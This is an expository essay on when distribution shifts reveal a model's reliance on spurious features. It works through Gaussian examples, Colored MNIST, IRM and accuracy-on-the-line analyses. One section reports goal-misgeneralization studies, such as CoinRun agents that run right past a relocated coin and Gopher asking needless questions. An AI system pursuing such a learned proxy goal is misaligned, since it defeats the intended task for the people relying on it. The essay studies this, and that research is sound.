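The core-only predictor loses 15 points, while the full-feature predictor, which uses the shortcut, loses less than one. A researcher who looked only at these scores would call the full-feature predictor robust and the core-only predictor fragile. That is true for this shift, but the scores don't show how either predictor would perform at a hospital where the drain had a different association with the label. Degrading the images further would only widen the gap.

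This example doesn't strictly fit the definition of a core feature, whose relation to the label should not change at all. It isn't covariate shift either, because $C$ is now weaker evidence than before, so the same pair of measurements implies a different probability of disease. The example is still useful because poor image quality is a large part of what people mean by a severe shift.

### What has to be preserved

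Taken literally, the rule that a shift reveals nothing when the spurious feature keeps its relation to the label is false. If we swap the two means, so that the core mean is 2 and the spurious mean is 1, the full-feature predictor uses the sign of $2C + Z$ and again scores 98.7%, while the core-only predictor scores 97.7%. Now suppose the correlation between the two features within each class rises from 0 to 0.9, while both means and both variances stay the same. Something like this could happen if a new machine's exposure varied from image to image and pushed both measurements up or down together.

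Each feature taken alone has exactly the same relation to the label as before. The core-only predictor therefore stays at 97.7%. But the noise in $2C + Z$ no longer partly cancels. Its variance rises from 5 to

$$2^2 + 1^2 + 2 \times 2 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 8.6,$$

and the full-feature predictor's accuracy falls to $\Phi(5/\sqrt{8.6})$, or 95.6%. It now scores lower than the core-only predictor, so this is a revealing shift. Any correlation above about 0.31 would have been enough.

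The spurious feature has become misleading in combination with the core feature. For example, an input with $C = 0.5$ and $Z = 1$ is positive with probability 98% in the training distribution. After the shift, the two noise terms tend to be similar. They would be 2.5 and 2 if the label were negative, but $-1.5$ and 0 if it were positive, so the probability of a positive label drops to 7%. The best predictor in the new distribution would subtract a multiple of $Z$ from $C$ to cancel the shared noise, and would be right 99.7% of the time. The full-feature predictor still adds $Z$, so it counts much of the same noise twice.

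Bayes' rule shows which part of the situation changed:

$$P(Y=y \mid C=c, Z=z) \;\propto\; P(Y=y \mid Z=z)\; P(C=c \mid Y=y, Z=z).$$

The first factor on the right is the spurious association. The second is the distribution of the core feature among examples with the same label and spurious feature value. The correlation changes this second factor, which changes the group accuracies in the group sum but not the shares. If a shift preserves both factors, it also preserves the probability of the label given both features, so the covariate-shift argument applies and the full-feature predictor cannot be outperformed.

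A change in that probability makes a revealing shift possible but does not guarantee one, as the halved core mean showed. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proves that reliance does do harm in one important case. Its result concerns squared error, for a predictor $h$ that outputs a number. Let $\bar h$ be the same predictor averaged over the spurious feature, with the core features held fixed. If, in the new distribution, the spurious feature carries no information about $Y$ beyond what the core features supply, then

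$$E\big[(h - Y)^2\big] = E\big[(\bar h - Y)^2\big] + E\big[(h - \bar h)^2\big].$$

The last term is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes. It is positive for any predictor that relies on the feature, so removing the reliance always lowers the error. Without the condition, the right-hand side has another term, $-2E[Y(h - \bar h)]$. This term is negative when the spurious feature still moves predictions towards the truth, and it can be large enough to outweigh the extra variation. Relying on the feature then lowers the error on a test meant to expose that reliance.

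### CoinRun

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for certain outcomes. The counterpart of a spurious feature is a proxy goal, which earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. The best-known demonstration is several years old and used a small network playing a simple video game.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left, has to avoid obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. A program can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the end. New levels therefore test the agent's skill at getting past obstacles, but they can't be used to tell whether it seeks the coin or just runs to the right.

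Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. They then moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. To test whether it was heading for the end wall, where the coin used to be, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

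The number of coins collected would have been weak evidence of the agent's goal by itself. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding obstacles. Its behaviour was clearer evidence, since in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues raised the score to 71.70% with a method in which a person chooses between two possible goals, but the method is proprietary to their company, so the result is harder to check.

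Langosco and colleagues also found that goal generalisation improved greatly when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. That figure doesn't apply to every game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Training on such a level gives no signal against the proxy. In experiments on three maze games, ordinary training succeeded only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Methods that seek out levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score usually needed fewer. When training contained no distinguishing levels, such a method could succeed only if it could create some by editing existing levels.

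A language-model experiment shows that a visible change in the task may still not reveal which goal the model learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each example had exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to request from the user. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, which is equally consistent with the intended goal of asking for whatever is missing and with a goal of asking at least one question before answering. Expressions with no unknowns distinguish the two goals, and on these Gopher asked redundant questions, such as what the value of 6 was.

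It is also hard to predict from the training task which of two matching features an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced it more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. In their mazes, shape generally influenced agents more than colour, and agents retrained on a second object kept some of their preference for the features of the first.

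## How far the association must move

The full-feature predictor performs better than the core-only predictor before a shift, and the shift reveals reliance only if it eliminates all of that advantage. With two labels, counting is enough to check this for any pair of distributions. The check is elementary arithmetic rather than a published theorem.

### Counting the disagreements

Where the two predictors give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so those inputs cannot put either one ahead. Where they give different answers and there are only two labels, exactly one of them is right. Let $D$ be the set of inputs on which they disagree, $Q(D)$ the share of such inputs in the new distribution, and $p$ the share of the disagreements in which the core-only predictor is right. The full-feature predictor is right in the remaining $1-p$, so

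$$\mathrm{acc}_Q(f_{\text{core}}) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f_{\text{full}}) = Q(D)\,\big[p - (1-p)\big] = Q(D)\,(2p-1).$$

A shift is therefore revealing if and only if the predictors disagree on some inputs and the core-only predictor is right on more than half of those inputs.

In the earlier example, the drain classifier and the classifier that ignores drains disagree on 290 of 1,000 patients, and the one that ignores drains is correct on 41.4% of those. The formula gives $0.29 \times (2 \times 0.414 - 1) = -0.05$, which matches the drain classifier's five-point lead. At the hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment, the two disagree on 500 of 1,000 patients. The classifier that ignores drains is correct on 400 of those, or 80%, so it leads by 30 points.

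The number of disagreements affects only the size of the lead. By the covariate-shift argument, changing how often the inputs in $D$ occur cannot raise $p$ above one half, so the probability of the label given the input must change for at least some of those inputs.

With more than two labels, both predictors can be wrong in different ways. The condition then compares how often each is right:

$$\mathrm{acc}_Q(f_{\text{core}}) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f_{\text{full}}) = Q(D)\,\big[P(f_{\text{core}} \text{ right} \mid D) - P(f_{\text{full}} \text{ right} \mid D)\big].$$

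Suppose a core-only predictor and a full-feature predictor classify animal photographs. Of the photographs they disagree on, the core-only predictor is right on 35%, the full-feature predictor on 25%, and neither on the other 40%. The shift is revealing because the core-only predictor is right more often than the full-feature predictor. Being right on more than half of the disagreements is still sufficient, but no longer necessary.

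The condition is exact, but it describes the result of a shift and gives little information about the cause. To find out how much a spurious association has to change, we need to know how the features and the label are related. Colored MNIST is a convenient case because its designers chose every probability.

### Colored MNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in all three domains, so shape is the core feature and colour is the spurious one.

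If the training domains are equally large, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training data. Colour is right and shape wrong in $0.85 \times 0.25$, or 21%, of the images, while shape is right and colour wrong in $0.15 \times 0.75$, or 11%. Colour is therefore more likely to be right when the two conflict, so the full-feature predictor always follows colour. Its accuracy in any domain is the rate at which colour matches the label there, while the core-only predictor's accuracy is always 75%.

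| Colour matches the label (accuracy of the full-feature predictor) | Images on which the predictors disagree | Disagreements in which the core-only predictor is right | Lead of the core-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 25 | −15 |
| 80 | 35 | 43 | −5 |
| 75 | 37.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 40 | 56 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 10 | 70 | 96 | 65 |

The first three columns are per cent and the last is percentage points.

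The shift reveals reliance on colour only when colour matches the label less than 75% of the time. In a test domain where they match 80% of the time, a classifier that follows colour still scores five points higher than one that ignores it. A researcher might nevertheless take the colour follower's drop from 85% to 80% as evidence that the test has exposed the shortcut. The association doesn't have to reverse, because at 70% a classifier that follows colour already scores lower than one that ignores it, even though colour still matches the label much more often than not.

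Neither training domain would reveal reliance on the spurious feature in a classifier trained on both, since 80% and 90% are both above the threshold. IRM nevertheless learns from the difference between them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, says that the method's success depends on spurious correlations that vary across the training environments, and it builds its environments by varying the strength of those correlations. A change too small to reveal reliance through accuracy can still be large enough for a learning method to detect that a feature is unstable.

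The test domain, at 10%, is far beyond the threshold, and the 2019 scores reflect this. Those scores are averages over ten runs with small, fully connected networks.

| | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

All figures are accuracy in per cent.

The network trained on grey images is the closest real counterpart of the core-only predictor, and it scores 56 points higher than ordinary ERM in the test domain. The ERM network is close to a pure colour follower, which would score 10% in that domain. ERM scores 17.1%, the same as a classifier that followed the shape on 11% of images and the colour on the rest. ERM's training accuracy is also slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, presumably because the network memorised some training images.

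Researchers still use this design. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) keeps the same label noise, trains on a 90% match between colour and label, and tests on a 10% match. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) reports that ERM still degrades badly when the colours reverse, while the paper's own method performs about as well as IRM without needing training data sorted into domains. Some datasets with this name have a different threshold. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports OOD accuracy of up to 94.5% for IRM on its version. No classifier that ignores colour could reach that figure if a quarter of the labels were random, so these scores are not comparable with those from 2019.

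The same dependence on a large shift appears in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), which added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. Domain generalization methods improved significantly on ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the correlation flipped. Even then, these methods did poorly compared with a model trained on data without the artificial correlation, so a shift that reveals ERM's reliance can let them beat ERM but doesn't ensure that they perform well.

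### Reliance that accuracy cannot reveal

In the original design, colour predicted the label better than shape did. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and also studied a version in which shape is the better predictor. In that version, shape matches the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain.

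The predictor that minimises squared error on the pooled training data outputs a value between −1 and 1, whose sign is the predicted label. It outputs 0.94 when shape and colour both indicate the positive label, and 0.45 when only shape does. The predictor uses colour, but its sign always follows the shape, so it gives the same answer as the core-only predictor on every image, and the set $D$ is empty. Both predictors stay at 90% accuracy under any change in the colours, including a complete reversal.

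The squared error does show the reliance on colour. The ERM predictor's loss, which Kamath and colleagues define as half the squared error, rises from about 0.15 in training to about 0.3 when the colours reverse, while the loss of a predictor that uses only shape stays at 0.18. The two predictors have equal loss when colour matches the label about 66% of the time.

Even where accuracy can reveal reliance, the association may have to move a different distance before the loss does. In the original Colored MNIST, the ERM predictor is less accurate than the core-only predictor when colour matches the label less than 75% of the time, but its squared error is larger only when the match rate is below about 70%. If colour matches the label in 72% of test images, the core-only predictor is more accurate, but the ERM predictor has the lower squared error. A statement that a shift is large enough should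 therefore name the performance measure as well as the two distributions.

Kamath and colleagues constructed the second version to expose a weakness in IRM. On it, the usual, linear form of IRM learns a predictor that uses colour more than ERM's does. When the colours reverse, its loss is 0.38, worse than ERM's, although its accuracy is again 90%. On a benchmark that reported only accuracy, ERM, linear IRM and the shape-only predictor would tie.

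### Two normally distributed features

The colour in Colored MNIST has only two values, so a single number describes how closely it follows the label. But a continuous measurement can become less informative in several ways. Consider the Gaussian model from the previous section, with a core mean of 1, a spurious mean of 2 and unit variances. The full-feature predictor uses the sign of $C + 2Z$ and has 98.7% accuracy in training, while the core-only predictor has 84.1%.

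Now let the spurious mean change from 2 to $m$, with everything else as before. For a positive example, $C + 2Z$ has mean $1 + 2m$ and variance $1 + 4 = 5$. Negative examples are the mirror image, so the full-feature predictor's accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+2m)/\sqrt{5}\big)$. The core-only predictor's accuracy is still $\Phi(1)$. Since $\Phi$ increases with its argument, the shift is revealing if and only if

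$$\frac{1+2m}{\sqrt{5}} < 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m < \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2} \approx 0.618.$$

| New spurious mean | Full-feature predictor | Core-only predictor | Best predictor for the new distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 98.7 | 84.1 | 98.7 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.618 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 88.0 |
| 0 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| −2 | 9.0 | 84.1 | 98.7 |

The last three columns are accuracy in per cent.

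Halving the spurious mean lowers the full-feature predictor's score by almost eight points but does not reveal the reliance, because the predictor remains well ahead. Setting the mean to 0, which removes the association, reveals the reliance clearly. Reversing the association is therefore sufficient in this example but not necessary.

The last column helps to explain why the threshold lies above zero. At a spurious mean of 0.618, the spurious feature $Z$ alone would still give the right answer 73% of the time, and someone who knew the new distribution could use it to gain four points over the core-only predictor. The full-feature predictor gains nothing because it still gives $Z$ the weight that was right in training, which is now more than three times too large.

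Added noise can have the same effect, even if the mean of the spurious feature for each label doesn't change. If the spurious mean stays at 2 and the variance of $Z$ rises from 1 to $v$, the mean of $C + 2Z$ stays at 5 and its variance becomes $1 + 4v$. The shift is therefore revealing when $5/\sqrt{1+4v} < 1$, or $v > 6$. At a variance of 4, the full-feature predictor scores 88.7%, still better than the predictor that uses only $C$. At a variance of 9, it scores 79.4%, which is worse.

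The signal-to-noise ratio, here the mean of $Z$ for positive examples divided by its standard deviation, doesn't determine on its own when a shift becomes revealing. The ratio is 2 in training. The shift becomes revealing once the ratio falls below 0.618 if the mean shrinks, but below $2/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.82, if the noise grows. The thresholds differ because the full-feature predictor multiplies the extra noise by the weight learned in training, which hurts its performance in a way the ratio doesn't capture.

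### The general inequality

The same calculation works for any means and variances. Write $r = \mu_C/\sigma_C$ for the signal-to-noise ratio of the core feature and $b = \mu_Z/\sigma_Z^2$ for the weight that the training distribution gives to $Z$. The full-feature predictor answers with the sign of $(\mu_C/\sigma_C^2)\,C + bZ$. Suppose that $Z$ has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ in the new distribution, and that the core feature has not changed. The score then has mean $r^2 + bm$ and variance $r^2 + b^2s^2$ for positive examples. The core-only predictor's accuracy is $\Phi(r)$, so the shift is revealing if and only if

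$$\frac{r^2 + bm}{\sqrt{r^2 + b^2 s^2}} < r, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad b\,m < r\left(\sqrt{r^2 + b^2 s^2} - r\right).$$

The right-hand side of the second form is positive whenever $Z$ varies, so if the spurious feature had a positive weight in training, a new mean of zero or below always satisfies the inequality. Removing the association is therefore always enough in this model, and so is weakening it past a certain point.

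The inequality assumes that the noise in $C$ and the noise in $Z$ remain independent. If they acquire a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the score gains a term $2rbs\rho$. This term explains the correlated-noise example in the previous section.

The required change also depends on how strong the shortcut was. In the following figures, the core mean and all variances are fixed at 1.

| Spurious mean in training | Threshold for the new mean | Share of the mean that has to disappear |
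|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.414 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.618 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.820 | 84% |

The mean of a weak shortcut has to fall by about half, and that of a strong one has to fall by most of its value. As the training mean grows, the full-feature predictor comes to depend almost entirely on $Z$, and the threshold approaches 1, the mean of the core feature. The comparison is then between $Z$ alone and the core feature alone, as in Colored MNIST. A benchmark that weakened every spurious association by 60% would reveal reliance on the two weaker shortcuts in the table but not on the two stronger ones, which the classifier depends on most.

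With several spurious features, only the weighted sum of their means matters. Suppose there are one core feature and two spurious features, each with mean 1 and variance 1, so that the full-feature predictor adds all three with equal weight and is right 95.8% of the time. If the new distribution reverses the first spurious mean to −1 but raises the second to 3, the total and the accuracy stay the same. The test doesn't reveal the predictor's reliance on spurious features, because the increase in the second offsets the reversal of the first. Reversal is sufficient in the single-feature model, but reversing one of several spurious features may not be.

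Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a Gaussian model of this kind with any number of core and spurious features. One of their results states how large a reversal must be for ERM to fail almost completely, with an error rate of at least 97.5%. In the example with a core mean of 1 and a spurious mean of 2, with a single training distribution and equally common labels, their condition becomes

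$$-2m \ge 1 + \sqrt{20}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \le -2.74.$$

A shift can reveal reliance on spurious features without causing a collapse like the one in Colored MNIST. The core-only predictor overtakes the full-feature predictor when the mean falls to 0.618, but the full-feature predictor falls below chance only when the mean drops below −0.5. A researcher who looks only for collapses will therefore miss many revealing shifts.

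Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a classifier that shows why even a large shift can fail to expose a particular network. It uses only core features on inputs close to the training data and the full-feature rule elsewhere, so it agrees with the core-only predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training examples. Their theorem guarantees that this classifier fails only when the new spurious mean is far from every training mean and from the mirror image of each. The mirror images matter because training examples with the opposite label lie there. If a test exactly reversed a training association, the classifier would use core features on the test inputs and could pass where the full-feature predictor fails. The construction is artificial, but it is a reason not to treat a pass as proof that a network has learned the core-only rule.

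### When the noise is not normal

The Gaussian model gives a single threshold because the mean and variance completely determine a normal distribution, but they don't determine distributions in general. The full-feature predictor's margin is its score multiplied by the true label, so the predictor is right when the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is 1.5 for 80% of patients and −1 for the other 20% at one hospital, and 0.5 for 80% and 3 for the other 20% at a second. The margin has mean 1 and variance 1 at both, but the predictor is right about 80% of patients at the first hospital and all of them at the second. If the core-only predictor is right about 84.1% of patients at both, only the first hospital reveals the reliance. A rule based only on the margin's mean and variance therefore can't classify both hospitals correctly.

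A weaker assumption than normality still allows some conclusions. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution. If the margin has mean $M$ and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, the chance that it exceeds its mean by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-t^2/2\tau^2}$, and the same limit applies on the other side. When $M$ is negative, the predictor is right only if the margin rises above its mean by more than $|M|$, so

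$$\mathrm{acc}_Q(f_{\text{full}}) \le e^{-M^2/2\tau^2}.$$

If this bound is below the core-only predictor's accuracy, the shift must be revealing. When $M$ is positive, the same reasoning gives a lower bound on accuracy, $1 - e^{-M^2/2\tau^2}$. If that bound is at least as high as the core-only predictor's accuracy, the shift cannot be revealing.

The example with core mean 1 and spurious mean 2 shows how loose these bounds are. There, $M = 1 + 2m$ and $\tau^2 = 5$. The upper limit guarantees a revealing shift when the new spurious mean $m$ is below −1.16, and the lower limit rules one out when $m$ is above 1.65. Between those values, the tail bounds don't determine whether the shift is revealing, although the exact Gaussian threshold is 0.618. Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and the variance, improves the guarantee slightly, to −0.99. Both bounds guarantee a revealing shift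 only if the association reverses.

Assumptions about tails tend to produce a sufficient condition and a different necessary condition, with a gap between them. They suit results about severe failure, where a rough bound is enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that their proof technique for nonlinear data would apply to any distribution that is concentrated enough around its mean, such as a sub-Gaussian distribution.

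### The published conditions

The closest published statement to these calculations is in a workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) say that OOD accuracy reliably measures whether a model has learned causal features when the association between the non-causal features and the label either reverses or has a "sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio" in the new distribution. They describe this as one condition that identifies reliable tests, so there may be others.

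Both halves of that statement agree with the Gaussian example, where reversing the association reveals the reliance, as does weakening it enough or adding enough noise. Halving the spurious mean is not enough in that example, and the critical ratio depends on whether the signal shrinks or the noise grows. Even after a reversal, accuracy doesn't reveal the reliance if the full-feature and core-only predictors never disagree, as in the second problem of Kamath and colleagues, or if another spurious feature offsets the effect on accuracy.

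In the March 2025 abstract of their paper, Salaudeen and colleagues reported conditions under which a shift can be used to reliably assess a model's reliance on spurious correlations. In the final abstract, they say that they derive "necessary and sufficient conditions" for a shift to reveal that reliance, and that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold.

The change of wording affects how benchmarks should be judged. A benchmark that meets a sufficient condition will reveal reliance on spurious features, but one that fails it might still do so for some other reason. A benchmark can be ruled out only if it fails a necessary condition. In the Gaussian example, someone who treated reversal as necessary would reject a test with a spurious mean of 0, even though the core-only predictor is 17 points ahead on that test.

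An "if and only if" condition can apply widely or narrowly, depending on what it refers to. The disagreement count is necessary and sufficient for every pair of distributions with two labels, but only because it restates the outcome, and applying it requires both predictors and the true labels for the inputs on which they disagree. A condition on the mean and variance of the spurious feature would be easier to check before training. But the two hospitals with equal means and variances show that such a condition can be exact only within a restricted class of distributions, such as the normal ones. A claim that it is necessary and sufficient therefore depends on the assumptions of the theorem behind it.

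Other exact results have the same limitation. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) completely characterises how removing a spurious feature changes accuracy across test distributions, but only for linear regression with noiseless data and more weights than the training examples can determine. It compares trained models instead of ideal predictors. In this setting, removing the spurious feature can lower accuracy even on a balanced dataset, because the undetermined weights are set by the training procedure's inductive bias.

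How far the association must move also depends on what the predictor is compared with. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses a baseline that ignores the input and predicts from the overall distribution of labels. On a family of Gaussian test distributions indexed by a number $a$, one predictor does worse than this baseline whenever $a$ is above 5 or below −1, so a large move in either direction is harmful. Doing worse than this baseline is a much stronger sign of failure than doing worse than the core-only predictor, so the two thresholds should not be confused.

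Real data give some indirect support for the idea that the association must move far enough. Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that predictors using only causal features did worse out of distribution than predictors using every feature. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) attributes this to the datasets, in which the relation between the non-causal features and the label changed little or not at all, and argues that causal predictors do better when that relation shifts. This explanation fits the calculations above, provided the shift is large enough.

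## Accuracy on the line as a check on the test

To apply the conditions from the previous section, a researcher needs the core-only predictor, or at least its score on the new data. Researchers can approximate this predictor in Colored MNIST by using grey images, but nobody knows how to remove every shortcut from a chest X-ray. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore use a check that requires only ordinary models. The researcher trains many models and plots their OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy. If the points form a rising line, the researcher suspects that the benchmark is misspecified.

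### The original observation

Researchers had already found such lines when they rebuilt the test sets of well-known datasets and tested existing networks on the new versions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how far the pattern extends. They trained models independently on the same data, varying the design, random seed, training method and amount of data. They tested each model on held-out ID data and on OOD data, and plotted the two accuracies as one point. Their study covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers.

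The table lists the pairs of datasets reported to show clear lines. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line accounts for, so 1 means every point lies on the line.

| Training data | OOD test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
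| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, images from another source | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
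| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The models were usually less accurate on the OOD data, but the drop was predictable from their ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data changed its accuracy but kept it on the line. This pattern counts as evidence against harmful shortcuts because a model that gained ID accuracy from one would lose OOD accuracy.

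### The probit scale

Miller and colleagues applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the function $\Phi$ from the Gaussian examples, to the accuracies before plotting them. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, and it has no upper limit. An improvement from 98% to 99% is therefore as large on this scale as one from 50% to about 61%. Raw accuracies cannot follow a sloping line indefinitely because they cannot exceed 100%, and Miller and colleagues found that the lines were much straighter after the transform.

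In the Gaussian examples, the transform simply recovers the ratio of the score's mean to its standard deviation.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues state the pattern as a property of two distributions. There must be a slope $a$ and a tolerance $\epsilon \ge 0$ such that

$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)\big)\Big| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{for all } f.$$

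A positive $a$ gives accuracy on the line, and a negative $a$ gives accuracy on the inverse line. Because $a$ multiplies the OOD accuracy, the line has slope $1/a$ on a plot with OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A small tolerance $\epsilon$ means that every model lies close to the line. Almost any pair of distributions would qualify with a large enough $\epsilon$, so the definition is not very informative until $\epsilon$ is specified.

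### Why a revealing shift conflicts with the line

Suppose the slope is positive and both ideal predictors obey the bound. Write $u(f)$ for the probit of a classifier's ID accuracy and $v(f)$ for the probit of its OOD accuracy. The bound then gives

$$u(f_{\text{full}}) \le a\,v(f_{\text{full}}) + \epsilon, \qquad u(f_{\text{core}}) \ge a\,v(f_{\text{core}}) - \epsilon.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

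$$u(f_{\text{full}}) - u(f_{\text{core}}) \le a\,\big[v(f_{\text{full}}) - v(f_{\text{core}})\big] + 2\epsilon.$$

If the shift is revealing, the full-feature predictor has the lower OOD accuracy and the bracket is negative. Since $a$ is positive,

$$u(f_{\text{full}}) - u(f_{\text{core}}) < 2\epsilon.$$

The shift can therefore be revealing only if the full-feature predictor's ID advantage, on the probit scale, is less than twice the tolerance. Fitting the line with an intercept gives the same result because the intercept cancels in the subtraction. This condition is necessary but not sufficient.

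In Colored MNIST, the full-feature predictor has an ID accuracy of 85% and the core-only predictor 75%. Their probits are 1.04 and 0.67, a difference of 0.36, so a positive line with a tolerance below 0.18 rules out a revealing shift. At the first hospital, the drain classifier has an accuracy of 85% and its rival 80%. This shortcut is weaker, so the probits differ by only 0.19 and the tolerance would have to be below 0.10 to rule out a revealing shift.

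Published plots usually come with a correlation instead of a tolerance, and the two are easy to confuse. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the definition implies a Pearson correlation $R$ of roughly

$$|R| \gtrsim 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{|a|\,\sigma_Y},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ measures how widely the models are spread. A small tolerance therefore implies a strong correlation, but a strong correlation doesn't imply a small tolerance. Suppose the probits of the ID accuracies in some collection have a standard deviation of 1, which is the distance between 50% and 84.1%. With an $R^2$ of 0.96, the typical deviation from the line is $\sqrt{1-0.96} = 0.2$, which is already more than the 0.18 that Colored MNIST allows. Even an $R^2$ of 0.99 leaves a typical deviation of 0.1, and the largest deviation in the collection, which is what the tolerance has to cover, would be larger. Adding very bad models to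 a plot widens the spread and can raise the correlation without bringing the good models any closer to the line.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove that revealing shifts with a perfect positive line form a set of measure zero. Informally, a shift drawn at random from a continuous range would have no chance of being one. The derivation above is consistent with this, because with a tolerance of zero, the full-feature predictor's advantage would have to be negative, which is impossible since it has the highest ID accuracy by definition. For real benchmarks, whose lines always have some scatter, the version with $2\epsilon$ is more useful. In the 2024 workshop paper, Salaudeen and colleagues come closer to this version, claiming only that benchmarks with a reversed association lack a strong positive correlation.

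### Why so many shifts produce a line

Miller and colleagues also offer a theory of when lines appear, and it helps to explain why a change in a spurious association is different from most other changes. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d$ dimensions, with mean $\mu y$ and independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each. The shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and moves the mean by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. If $\theta$ is a linear classifier's vector of weights, scaled to length 1, its accuracies satisfy

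$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta^\top\Delta.$$

The first term is a straight line with a positive slope, and the second is the deviation from it. In high dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed vector, so $\theta^\top\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Their simulation uses 100,000 dimensions, which makes this about 0.003, so the models lie almost exactly on the line.

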